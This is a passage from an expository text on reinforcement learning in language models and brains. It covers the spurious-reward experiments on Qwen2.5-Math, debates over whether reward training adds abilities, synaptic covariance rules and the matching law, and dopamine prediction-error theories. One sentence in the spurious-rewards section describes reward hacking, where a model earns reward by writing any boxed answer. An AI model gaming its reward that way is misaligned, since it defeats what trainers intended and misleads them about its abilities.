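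Such accidents tend to cancel over many groups. Given the same text so far, the model picks the next token at random according to its probabilities, so each choice is a small randomised experiment. In the long run, a token that makes no difference accompanies success no more often than its alternatives. The unit that learned to rely on a switch's click had no such protection, because the switch and the click always occurred together in its training data. But the cancelling takes many samples, and once luck has made an irrelevant phrase common, nothing pushes its probability back down. In a longer answer, more tokens share a single reward. Reward training therefore extracts far less information from each page of text than next-token prediction, which corrects every token separately. Scoring the intermediate steps as well, with process rewards, narrows the gap if someone can check the steps.

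### Rewards that carry no information

A reward assigned by coin toss doesn't correlate with any action, so by the covariance formula it should produce no learning on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. They used GRPO in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. They replaced this check with progressively worse ones and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems on which the model started at 49.4%.

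| What earned the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

The box reward makes it easy for a model to reward hack, or earn reward in a way the trainers did not intend, but accuracy still rose. In two other model families, Llama and OLMo, accuracy mostly stayed flat or fell with the uninformative rewards.

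Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before any reward training. It could not run the code, so it wrote down the output it predicted. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than answers without. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Shao and colleagues then induced this behavior without training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

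But code does not explain all of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from answers containing code, the box reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured largely correct reasoning, an explanation that cannot apply to rewards assigned by coin toss.

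Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from coin-toss rewards to clipping. Wu, Zhang and colleagues work through the arithmetic in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). With a 20% limit, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has an allowed range of 0.4 to 0.6. Outside that range, clipping cancels updates that would move the probability further away and keeps those that would bring it back. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper bound of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random updates can therefore trigger the correction only at the lower bound, so tokens that the model already favours become even more likely, whatever the reward. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, runs without clipping did not reproduce the steady gain, although results varied a lot between random seeds.

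Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. They agree that clipping makes the model more confident but deny that confidence by itself improves accuracy.

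Wu and colleagues think that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the model, it completed none. Part of the apparent gain also only made up for a low starting score, since the model did far better without the chat template (the fixed layout that wraps a conversation) than with it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also criticize this literature, arguing that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting alone achieves.

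To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained on 700 of each length. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined it. Shao and colleagues' own results are similar. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

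Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot explain the gains from random rewards, because a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers also improved with them, while a smaller Qwen-Math model did not. The small model's failure to improve suggests that contamination is not enough. The Llama result is weaker evidence than it looks, since they report that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Their alternative is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. This explains why strong models train more smoothly, but in their formula the average damage equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have delivered. The expected signal is therefore zero, and it is hard to see where a gain would come from.

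Contamination seems to be the largest part of the explanation for MATH-500, and the coding habit and the template also contribute. The role of clipping is unsettled. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the switch from reasoning to recall to particular layers of the network. None of these explanations involves the model learning any mathematics from the coin toss.

### Selecting abilities or adding them

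A further claim is that correct rewards, too, only bring out abilities a model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% on it but a pass@256 of about 92%. Raising *k* therefore shifts the measure from how reliably a model solves problems to how many it can solve at all.

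Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For example, training might raise a model's success rate from 30% to 90% on one problem and lower it from 1% to zero on another. Average pass@1 would then rise from 15.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 would fall from about 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better at *k* = 1, but the base models (the same models before reward training) overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its reward-trained version at *k* = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read one base model's answers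 to the hardest questions it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions. Distillation, which trains a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised pass@*k* at every *k*.

GRPO's formula suggests why. Suppose that a correct approach has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each answer, and the model answers each question eight times. More than 99% of these groups of eight won't include the approach. If every answer in such a group fails, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no learning signal. If another approach succeeds, training makes that approach more likely and the rare one even less likely.

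*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four reward-trained models, token by token, with their base models. Given the same preceding text, a trained model and its base ranked different tokens first at only 1 to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. At those positions, the trained model's top token was almost always among the base model's top five, with an average rank of about two. When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, the base model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. Random replacements did not help.

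The exact match is expected, because both models always took their most likely token, so replacing every token on which they disagree reproduces the trained model's answer. The informative finding is how few replacements it takes. A second experiment gives the claim more support. Akgül and colleagues built a method without reinforcement learning that adjusts only the uncertain positions. It used tens of problems and took minutes on a single graphics processor, and it matched or beat full reward training on mathematics tests.

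This may make reward training mere selection at the level of tokens, but not necessarily at the level of whole answers. The base model might practically never produce a particular sequence, even if it finds every token in it plausible. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, 3% is 30 tokens. If the base model gave each of those a probability of one in five, it would make all 30 choices about once in $10^{21}$ attempts. Many other sequences might do just as well, which would make a correct answer more likely than that.

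*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that if the base model produces the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of rewards that training needs grows roughly as $1/\alpha$, which is manageable when $\alpha$ is not tiny. If the base model does hardly better than guessing, training with a reward for the final answer alone may require a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the answer's length. A process reward, which scores the intermediate steps, avoids this exponential growth. For example, with 10 possible tokens at each of 20 positions, blind guessing finds the one correct answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts on average, but a checker that confirms each token as it comes reduces the search to about 200 tries. The proofs cover a simplified model that trains only its last layer and has a single correct answer to each question,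 so they do not establish the limit for any actual chatbot. In this simplified setting, the obstacle is finding a first success, which the update can then strengthen.

There is also evidence that reward training adds abilities. Yue and colleagues contrast their result with Atari games and Go, where systems discovered new strategies through trial and error and surpassed people. They suspect that language models lack good ways to explore the vast space of possible texts, or lack the repeated interaction with an environment that would produce new experience. In Wu and colleagues' clean arithmetic test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards exceeded the best of 16 attempts by its base model, apparently by chaining single steps that it already did well. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not manage this, and 16 attempts is far fewer than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed. Shao and colleagues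 found that with correct rewards, the share of answers containing code first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. They take this as a sign of real learning, which none of the uninformative rewards produced.

Akgül and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which reward training produced genuine gains on problems that were difficult for the base model but not out of reach. That suggests a way past the barrier. Once training has made one kind of step reliable, longer solutions that depend on it become likely enough to appear in a group, which brings harder problems within reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, which controls the order in which a model meets its problems, can take it beyond what its base model can do.

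The experiments on open models mostly used 32 billion weights or fewer and modest amounts of training. Shao and colleagues suggest that reward training teaches no new reasoning, but only for the amounts of computing available to open-source projects. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would overtake the base model. Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts, *k*, the base model is allowed. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large *k* even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. They chose values of *k* up to about a thousand because a laboratory can practically run that many attempts. By this standard, training that raised a success rate from one in a million to nine in ten would count as adding an ability, even if the base model already considered each step along the way.

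## How synapses can correlate activity with reward

A real synapse could plausibly have access to everything the mouse's learning rule requires. It sits between the two neurons whose activity matters, and chemicals in the brain, such as dopamine, carry a signal to many synapses at once. The timing is harder to explain, because the reward usually arrives after the activity that led to it has ended.

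### A mark that waits for the reward

Theorists deal with the delay by means of a three-factor rule, which works in steps:

1. The sending neuron is active and the receiving neuron responds. The synapse between them acquires a temporary mark, called an eligibility trace, but its strength stays the same for now.
2. The trace fades. If it halves every second, about a thousandth of it remains after ten seconds.
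3. A reward signal reaches all the synapses. Each one changes in proportion to the trace it still carries, so a synapse without a trace does not change.

As a formula, with $R$ for the reward, $\bar R$ for the average reward and $e_i$ for the trace at synapse *i*:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(R-\bar R)\,e_i$$

An outcome better than average strengthens the synapses marked by a trace of recent activity, and a worse one weakens them. The trace fades, so if the door of Thorndike's puzzle box opened five hundred seconds after the cat's successful action, no trace would remain and the reward could not strengthen the synapses that produced the action.

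For a neuron that fires at random, this rule is the policy gradient. Like the mouse, the neuron has two actions, firing ($s=1$) and staying silent ($s=0$). If its probability of firing, $p$, is the same S-shaped function of its total input, the three-factor rule with a trace of $(s-p)\,x_i$ is REINFORCE with the average reward as its baseline. The table shows the changes, leaving out the learning rate, for an active input ($x_i=1$) to a neuron that fires one time in five.

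| Neuron | Trace | Reward 0.5 above average | Reward 0.5 below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Stays silent | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

If firing has no effect on the reward, these changes cancel over many trials, because the small changes after silence are four times as common as the large ones after a spike.

The result extends to a whole network of such neurons. The log-probability of the network's activity is a sum with one term per neuron, like the sum over tokens for an answer, and each weight appears only in the term for the neuron it feeds. Every synapse can therefore compute its part of the network's gradient from local activity and the broadcast reward, even in hidden layers and without a backward pass, but only the average of its changes follows the gradient.

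The mark in step 1 was the product of joint activity, $s\,x_i$, rather than $(s-p)\,x_i$. If the same input recurs and the rule subtracts the average reward, both marks give the same average change, which is the input times the covariance of reward and firing. If some situations bring more reward than others, the rule needs a separate average for each, or it will strengthen whichever synapses are active in the more rewarding ones.

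### Why the rule leads to matching

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that animals choosing between two sources of reward divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they have received from each. For instance, an animal that gets 60% of its food from the left lever presses that lever about 60% of the time. *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity* (Loewenstein and Seung, 2006) proved that this matching law follows from a broad family of synaptic rules in which the change depends on the covariance between reward and neural activity.

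A short calculation shows why. Let $N$ be the activity of a neuron that influences the choice, and assume that it affects the reward only through the choice. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,N) = p_1\,(\bar N_1 - \bar N)\,(\bar R_1-\bar R_2)$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of choices that go to option 1, $\bar N_1$ is the neuron's average activity when the animal chooses that option, $\bar N$ is its overall average activity, and $\bar R_1$ and $\bar R_2$ are the average rewards per choice of each option. The synapse stops changing, on average, when the covariance is zero. If the animal still chooses both options and the neuron's activity differs between them, the covariance is zero only when $\bar R_1=\bar R_2$. Equal reward per choice is another form of the matching law. For example, if each lever yields half a reward per choice on average, 60 choices of the left lever earn 30 rewards and 40 choices of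 the right earn 20, which are 60% and 40% of the total. The result doesn't depend on how the neurons are wired together, as *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* also states.

Whether matching earns the most reward depends on how the options deliver rewards. In the first of three example cases, the left option always gives a reward with probability 0.4 and the right with probability 0.1. In the second, which experimenters call baiting, each option, if empty, refills with those same probabilities on each trial, and the reward stays until the animal collects it. In the third, the left option gives a reward with a probability of 1 minus its recent share of choices, like a bush that yields less the more often the animal visits it, while the right always gives one with probability 0.3.

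| How the options pay | Where the rule settles | Reward per choice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chances | Always left | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Baited options | Left on 6 choices in 7, at random | 0.44 | 0.45 (right on every seventh choice) |
| Left runs down with use | Left on 70% of choices | 0.30 | 0.42 (left on 35% of choices) |

With fixed chances, the two options can never give equal reward, so the rule keeps strengthening the better one until the animal chooses nothing else. This maximises reward in the mouse's situation. Under baiting, matching is the best an animal can do by choosing at random with fixed odds, as *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* notes, though a fixed sequence of choices does slightly better. The rule does badly in the third case, because the animal keeps choosing the bush until the bush is no better than the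 alternative. The animal then gets only as much reward as it would have by ignoring the bush.

A rule that correlates reward only with present activity fails in the third case because it misses that each visit also lowers the reward of later visits. Full REINFORCE would credit each choice with all the rewards that came after it. Loewenstein and Seung show that a synaptic rule can do the equivalent by adding up the covariances between the reward and all past activity, which generally leads to maximisation. A synapse would need a long-lasting trace for that, and such a trace would also pick up more activity unrelated to the reward. In *Operant matching as a Nash equilibrium of an intertemporal game*, Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009) also note that matching does not in general maximise reward. They write that people and animals remember their choices and care about the future, but may be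 unable to take the relationship between the two into account.

### When the subtraction is inexact

A covariance rule has to subtract an average, and living tissue rarely subtracts anything exactly. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, worked out what happens when the subtraction is incomplete. Let the synapse subtract a fraction $\alpha$ of the average reward and a fraction $\beta$ of the average activity. The average change is then

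$$\langle\Delta W\rangle = \eta\,\big(\mathrm{Cov}(R,N)+\gamma\,\bar R\,\bar N\big),\qquad \gamma=(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$$

Subtracting either average completely makes $\gamma$ zero, and subtracting 90% of both leaves it at only 0.01. But any remaining $\gamma$ strengthens the synapse on every trial, whether or not its activity was related to the reward. In a simulation that subtracted 90% of the average activity and none of the average reward, the synapse grew steadily without limit. Loewenstein had to add a decay term to stop this growth, representing the limits on how strong a real synapse can get.

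Behaviour changed much less than the synapses did. In the model, the choice depends on the ratio of two synaptic strengths, and the unwanted push affects both alike, so the animal drifts only slightly towards choosing the options equally often. An animal that should make 80% of its choices on the left might make somewhat fewer. Psychologists had already observed this deviation in many experiments and named it undermatching. Loewenstein notes that undermatching does not prove the theory, since other models predict it too, including ones in which one part of the brain tracks past income and another makes the choices. To distinguish these from his theory, he proposes making the reward depend directly on random fluctuations in the recorded neurons as well as on the animal's choices. A covariance rule would then change how choices depend on income, whereas the income-tracking models predict no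 change.

If the circuit that compares the options has a built-in bias towards one of them, an exact covariance rule compensates for it, but a mistuned rule does so only partly, and the remaining bias affects behaviour. Tolerance of mistuning also depends on the task having many solutions. In networks that store memories by covariance, far fewer combinations of weights work, so the same small error destroys most of the storage capacity.

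### A test in the fruit fly

Most of the evidence for matching comes from animals in which nobody has identified the relevant synapses. The fruit fly is an exception. It learns about smells in the mushroom body, where dopamine changes the synapses between neurons that represent odours (Kenyon cells) and the output neurons that guide behaviour. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) looked for a covariance rule in this circuit.

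The researchers put single flies in a Y-shaped arena. Each trial began with the fly in an arm filled with clean air, while the other two arms each contained a different odour. The fly chose an odour by reaching the end of the arm that contained it. The reward was a half-second pulse of red light that activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons. The fly tasted sugar but never became full, so it could continue for hundreds of trials. Flies quickly came to prefer an odour that always brought the reward. The researchers also tested six flies after removing one type of dopamine receptor from their Kenyon cells. These flies showed no detectable learning, unlike seven control flies.

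The matching test used 18 flies and baited options. Each fly made three blocks of 80 choices, with new baiting probabilities in each block. Across the 54 blocks, the ratio of choices closely followed the ratio of rewards, with slight undermatching. The simplest alternative explanation was that a fly repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an unrewarded one. The flies switched much more often than this predicts, and they took 15 to 20 trials to settle after the probabilities changed. Their choices therefore reflected more than the latest outcome, as expected if flies learn from the difference between a reward and a running average.

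Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that a plasticity rule involving expected reward could explain the matching. Other rules might also explain it, because the knock-out experiment shows where the learning happens but not which rule it follows, and Loewenstein and Seung's theorem shows only that covariance rules lead to matching. Researchers can test which rule applies in the fly by manipulating the synapses involved. *Covariance-based synaptic plasticity in an attractor network model accounts for fast adaptation* reports that a model with the same kind of rule also reproduces how quickly rats adjust when two levers deliver rewarding brain stimulation at changing rates.

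### Human practice as a policy gradient

Learning to throw is a harder problem than choosing between two smells. *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning* (Haith, 2026) argues that policy gradients also explain how physical skills slowly improve with practice. Its models describe the learner's movements rather than neurons. Each attempt is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution, whose centre moves towards attempts that go better than recent ones and away from those that go worse. The same rule adjusts the distribution's spread.

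In the throwing task, people swing a virtual ball on a cord around a post to knock over a skittle, and the release angle and speed determine the result. Nine participants first shifted their average throw and then, more slowly, reduced the variation between throws and learned which errors in angle and speed compensate for each other. The model, which was rewarded according to how close the ball came to the skittle, improved in the same order but was somewhat slower than they were to find a good average throw.

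In the second task, moving the left hand forwards and backwards moved a cursor left and right, and moving the right hand left and right moved it forwards and backwards. Thirteen participants practised this. Starting from random weights, the model learned the task in about 2,500 trials, as people did, but it needed about 1,000 of those to reach the level at which people began. Haith attributes people's head start to their understanding of the task. When he started the model from each participant's early performance, its later learning closely resembled theirs, and in both cases most of the improvement came from reduced variability.

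The similar speed is weak evidence, because Haith set the learning rates to match the human timescale, with a separate, slower rate for the spread in the cursor task. The order and pattern of improvement are more informative, but one of the journal's reviewers did not find them surprising, because a model with an adjustable centre and spread can hardly fail to reproduce learning in which both improve. The reviewer also pointed out that participants could see which way they had missed, so they could have used that error directly, as in the delta rule, instead of inferring a direction from a score. Another reviewer asked about generalisation, which the paper does not study. The journal's editors called the evidence convincing but thought the work fell short of a "general theory of motor learning", because it does not specify when the framework makes predictions that others do not.

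Haith says the reward in his models is graded, such as distance from the skittle, and that the learner might compute it internally. This is his reply to the idea that people learn from success and failure alone. He cites earlier work in which people with only hit-or-miss feedback found learning extremely hard, particularly when the movement had many dimensions.

### One signal for many neurons

More dimensions make learning from a single score harder for any system, and a brain has a great many. Suppose that each of $M$ neurons adds a small random variation $\xi_j$, with variance $\sigma^2$, to its activity, and that the reward changes by $\sum_j g_j\xi_j$, where $g_j$ is neuron *j*'s true effect. Neuron *i* correlates its own variation with the reward and gets

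$$\frac{\xi_i}{\sigma^2}\sum_j g_j\xi_j = g_i\frac{\xi_i^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\xi_i}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j\neq i} g_j\xi_j$$

The first term, the signal, averages to $g_i$, which is the correct value. The second term, the noise, averages to zero, but on any single trial it contains the effects of all the other neurons. If all neurons matter equally, the noise is typically $\sqrt{M-1}$ times as large as the signal. With about 100 neurons, it is ten times as large, and reducing it to the size of the signal takes averaging over about 100 trials. With 10,000 neurons, it takes about 10,000 trials.

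In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated how fast these methods learn in a single layer with $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs. When each method uses its best learning rate, varying the outputs and correlating the variations with the error is slower than gradient descent by a factor of $M$, and varying each weight is slower by a factor of $NM$. In one of their examples, a network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, the two methods are 25 and 500 times slower. If the learning rate is small enough, all the methods learn at the same speed, but only because gradient descent is then running far below its maximum speed.

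This limits what we can infer about synapses from Haith's results. His throwing model adjusts only five numbers, so one score per throw is enough to train it in a reasonable time. The same rule applied separately to every synapse involved in throwing could learn far more slowly.

How much slower this learning is than gradient descent depends on the task, because not every dimension matters. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, studied linear networks that learn to turn a fixed sequence of inputs into a fixed sequence of outputs, somewhat as a songbird learns its one song. Activity in real brains often varies along only about ten independent dimensions, even when many more neurons take part. In their analysis, the best learning speed depends on the number of outputs times this effective number of inputs.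 With 10 outputs and 100 inputs that vary along 10 dimensions, this product is 100 rather than 1,000. They also found that in such tasks, varying the weights can work as well as varying the neurons' activity, or better. A weight needs only one random change per trial, whereas variations in activity have to differ from moment to moment to explore a whole sequence. Learning in such tasks is still slower than gradient descent, but by a smaller factor.

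In *Reinforcement learning in populations of spiking neurons*, Urbanczik and Senn (2009) show that a little more feedback can help a lot. They simulated a population of neurons that classified 30 input patterns by majority vote. When a single reward was broadcast to every neuron, performance after 5,000 trials got worse as the population grew, because a neuron that had voted correctly was punished whenever the majority was wrong. Urbanczik and Senn compare this to a class that takes an exam and learns only whether most students passed.

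Urbanczik and Senn added a second broadcast signal, which carried the result of the vote. If most neurons fired and the decision was wrong, a neuron that stayed silent had been right, and its synapses could compute this from the two signals and a brief memory of the neuron's own activity. Urbanczik and Senn also reduced learning once the majority was large and correct, which let the neurons specialise in different patterns. Performance then improved with population size and approached 100%. It still did so, but more slowly, when the reward came a tenth of a second late and overlapped with the next pattern.

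The remedy works because each neuron's activity counts directly as a vote on the outcome, so a vote for the correct outcome always helps. The spikes of a neuron several layers back may help or hurt depending on the connections after it, and neither broadcast signal contains that information. The computer scientist Chung considers a single broadcast reward impractical for training deep networks for this reason, and much of the theory of learning in the cortex is a search for signals that differ from neuron to neuron.

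## What dopamine signals during learning

The synaptic rules described so far compare each reward with an average, and they change nothing until the reward arrives. An animal can do better if it also learns to predict rewards. Once a tone has come before food often enough, the animal expects food when it hears the tone, and its brain could use the tone to strengthen whatever the animal did just before it. Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm from computer science, works this way. According to the leading theory of dopamine, dopamine neurons broadcast this algorithm's error signal. If the theory is right, brains and machines can use the same formula to learn from reward.

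### The temporal-difference rule

The learner gives every situation, or state *s*, a value $V(s)$, which is its estimate of the reward still to come. If the estimates are right, the value of the present state equals the reward that arrives now plus the value of the next state. The temporal-difference error is the amount by which this fails:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The error $\delta_t$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner adds $\eta\,\delta_t$ to the value of the current state. The Rescorla-Wagner rule makes a similar correction once per trial, whereas this rule makes one at every moment, including moments without reward.

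Suppose a cue always comes before a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The cue arrives unpredictably after long waits, so assume the value of waiting stays at zero. The error at the cue is then the cue's value, and the error at the reward is 1 minus that value.

| Trial | Value of the cue at the start | Error at the cue | Error at the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
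| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward omitted after training | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Over training, the error moves from the reward to the cue. If the model divides the delay into several states, the error moves back through them one at a time. With one extra state in the middle, the second trial produces an error of 0.5 at that state, and an error appears at the cue only from the third trial on. Eligibility traces speed this up by letting one error correct several earlier states.

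The same error can also train a policy. An action that leads to a better state than expected produces a positive error straight away, and the error can replace "reward minus baseline" in the rule for the mouse at the junction.

### The match with dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send axons to many other regions, especially the striatum, which lies deep in the brain and helps animals learn about rewards and choose actions. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the formula with recordings from monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire in a burst. After a cue had regularly preceded the juice, the burst came at the cue, and the juice had little effect. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due. These results correspond to the first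 and last two rows of the table.

The responses last one or two tenths of a second, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*. Recordings alone cannot show that these bursts cause learning, so researchers have also produced them artificially. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) used light to imitate the natural burst in mice and found that it was enough to reinforce an action. The *Recent advances* review describes a similar experiment in monkeys, in which one picture came before juice and another came before the same juice plus a burst of dopamine stimulation. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the second picture, and their dopamine neurons responded to it more strongly.

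### A circuit that subtracts

The formula requires the brain to subtract the value at one moment from the value at the next, but the 1997 match did not reveal which cells do this. In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) found that D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, and dopamine neurons are together enough to approximate the subtraction. D1 neurons are those that carry the D1 dopamine receptor.

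A natural reward such as water activates much of the brain, so a dopamine response to water could originate almost anywhere. The researchers therefore replaced the water with light pulses that made dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens release about as much dopamine as a drop of water would, and they presented an odour before each stimulation. Over days of training, five mice developed the expected pattern, in which dopamine rose at the odour, rose less at the stimulation it predicted, and dipped when the stimulation did not come. D1 neurons became more active after the odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself, which is how an estimate of value should behave. The other main cell type in the striatum, which carries the D2 receptor, showed no such change.

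The response to the odour and the dip were both small, each about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. This may be because the stimulation was weak and confined to one side of the brain, but Campbell and colleagues also allow that natural rewards may supply something the light did not.

The stronger evidence comes from untrained mice, in which light activated the D1 neurons in set patterns to imitate a value signal. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when the D1 activity started and slowed or fell silent when it stopped. During long, steady D1 activity, dopamine settled below its starting level, and further below when the activity was stronger. If the circuit only measured change, dopamine would have returned to its starting level. The temporal-difference formula predicts the lower level, because if the value stays at 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at every step.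 The researchers used the size of this effect to estimate a discount factor of 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 that one earlier study found in mice performing a task, although another found about 0.9.

The circuit also seems to matter for real rewards. Silencing the same part of the nucleus accumbens with a drug reduced the dopamine response to an odour that predicted water and increased the response to the water that followed, as if the water had become a surprise. The response to unpredicted water did not change.

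Two outside scientists commented on the preprint in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026). Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, thought it strengthened the prediction-error theory. Kauê Costa pointed out that the mice were awake, so other regions could have contributed. He also said the case would be stronger if the stimulation changed what animals choose.

### Looking back from the reward

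An animal could learn what predicts a reward by waiting until the reward arrives and then searching its memory for what came before. This would take less work than predicting what follows every cue, because rewards are rarer than cues and most cues lead to nothing important. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) built a theory of learning on this idea in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* and called it ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor").

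In ANCCR, each reward updates an estimate of how often the cue comes before a reward, written $p(c|r)$. The model compares this with how often the cue would have come before by chance. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the backward-looking estimate into a prediction:

$$p(r|c) = p(c|r)\,\frac{p(r)}{p(c)}$$

If a tone precedes 90% of rewards but tones are three times as common as rewards, a reward follows 30% of tones. Once the link between a cue and reward is strong enough, the model treats the cue as a cause of reward, and the cue becomes an event whose own causes are worth finding. On this theory, dopamine marks such events rather than signaling an error in predicted value.

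In simulations, ANCCR reproduced most of the classic evidence for prediction errors, including blocking. Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for situations where the theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice.

| Situation | Prediction-error theory | ANCCR | Dopamine response observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice new to the laboratory get sugar water at random times | Shrinks with experience | Grows | Grew in every mouse |
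| A longer wait than usual before a drop | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| The delay from cue to reward goes from 3 to 9 seconds for good | Smaller at the cue | About the same | No significant change |
| Rewards stop altogether | Fades at the cue as licking stops | Outlasts the licking | Outlasted the licking |
| A second cue arrives before the first cue's reward | Negative | Weaker but positive | Weaker but positive |

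The growing dopamine response to random sugar water is hard to reconcile with a prediction-error signal, because an unpredicted reward should produce the largest error the first time. The mice also licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need to learn that sugar is good.

The longer delay is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of temporal-difference learning. With a discount factor of 0.53 per second, six extra seconds should cut the cue's value to about 2% of its original level. With a factor of 0.9, it would still fall by about half. The predicted drop is smaller if different dopamine neurons have different discount factors, as Campbell and colleagues suggest, because the cue would lose little value in the neurons with the highest factors.

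### What the defenders reply

Temporal-difference learning is a family of models, and the predictions in the table depend on which one is used. This is the main objection in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay by a researcher whose group works on the prediction-error theory. The essay also disputes that looking backwards distinguishes the two theories, since an error at the time of a reward already changes the value of earlier states. It argues that the real difference is that the classic model learns the expected reward at every moment, while the new one learns the probability that a cue came before an important event.

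The essay also offers evidence against ANCCR. In a 2020 experiment, the author's group trained mice in virtual reality, then suddenly moved them closer to a reward or farther away. Dopamine rose briefly after a jump forwards and fell after a jump backwards, as expected if it tracks the change in value. Jeong and colleagues claimed that ANCCR reproduces this result, but the author ran their code and did not find a match. ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a reward with a 90% chance is not delivered than when one with a 10% chance is not delivered.

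Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the theories more directly in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Thirty mice first learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time and odour B to nothing. The remaining 40% of trials had neither odour nor water. The researchers then split the mice into three groups. The first continued as before. The second got free water on 75% of the formerly empty trials. The third got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, signalled those trials.

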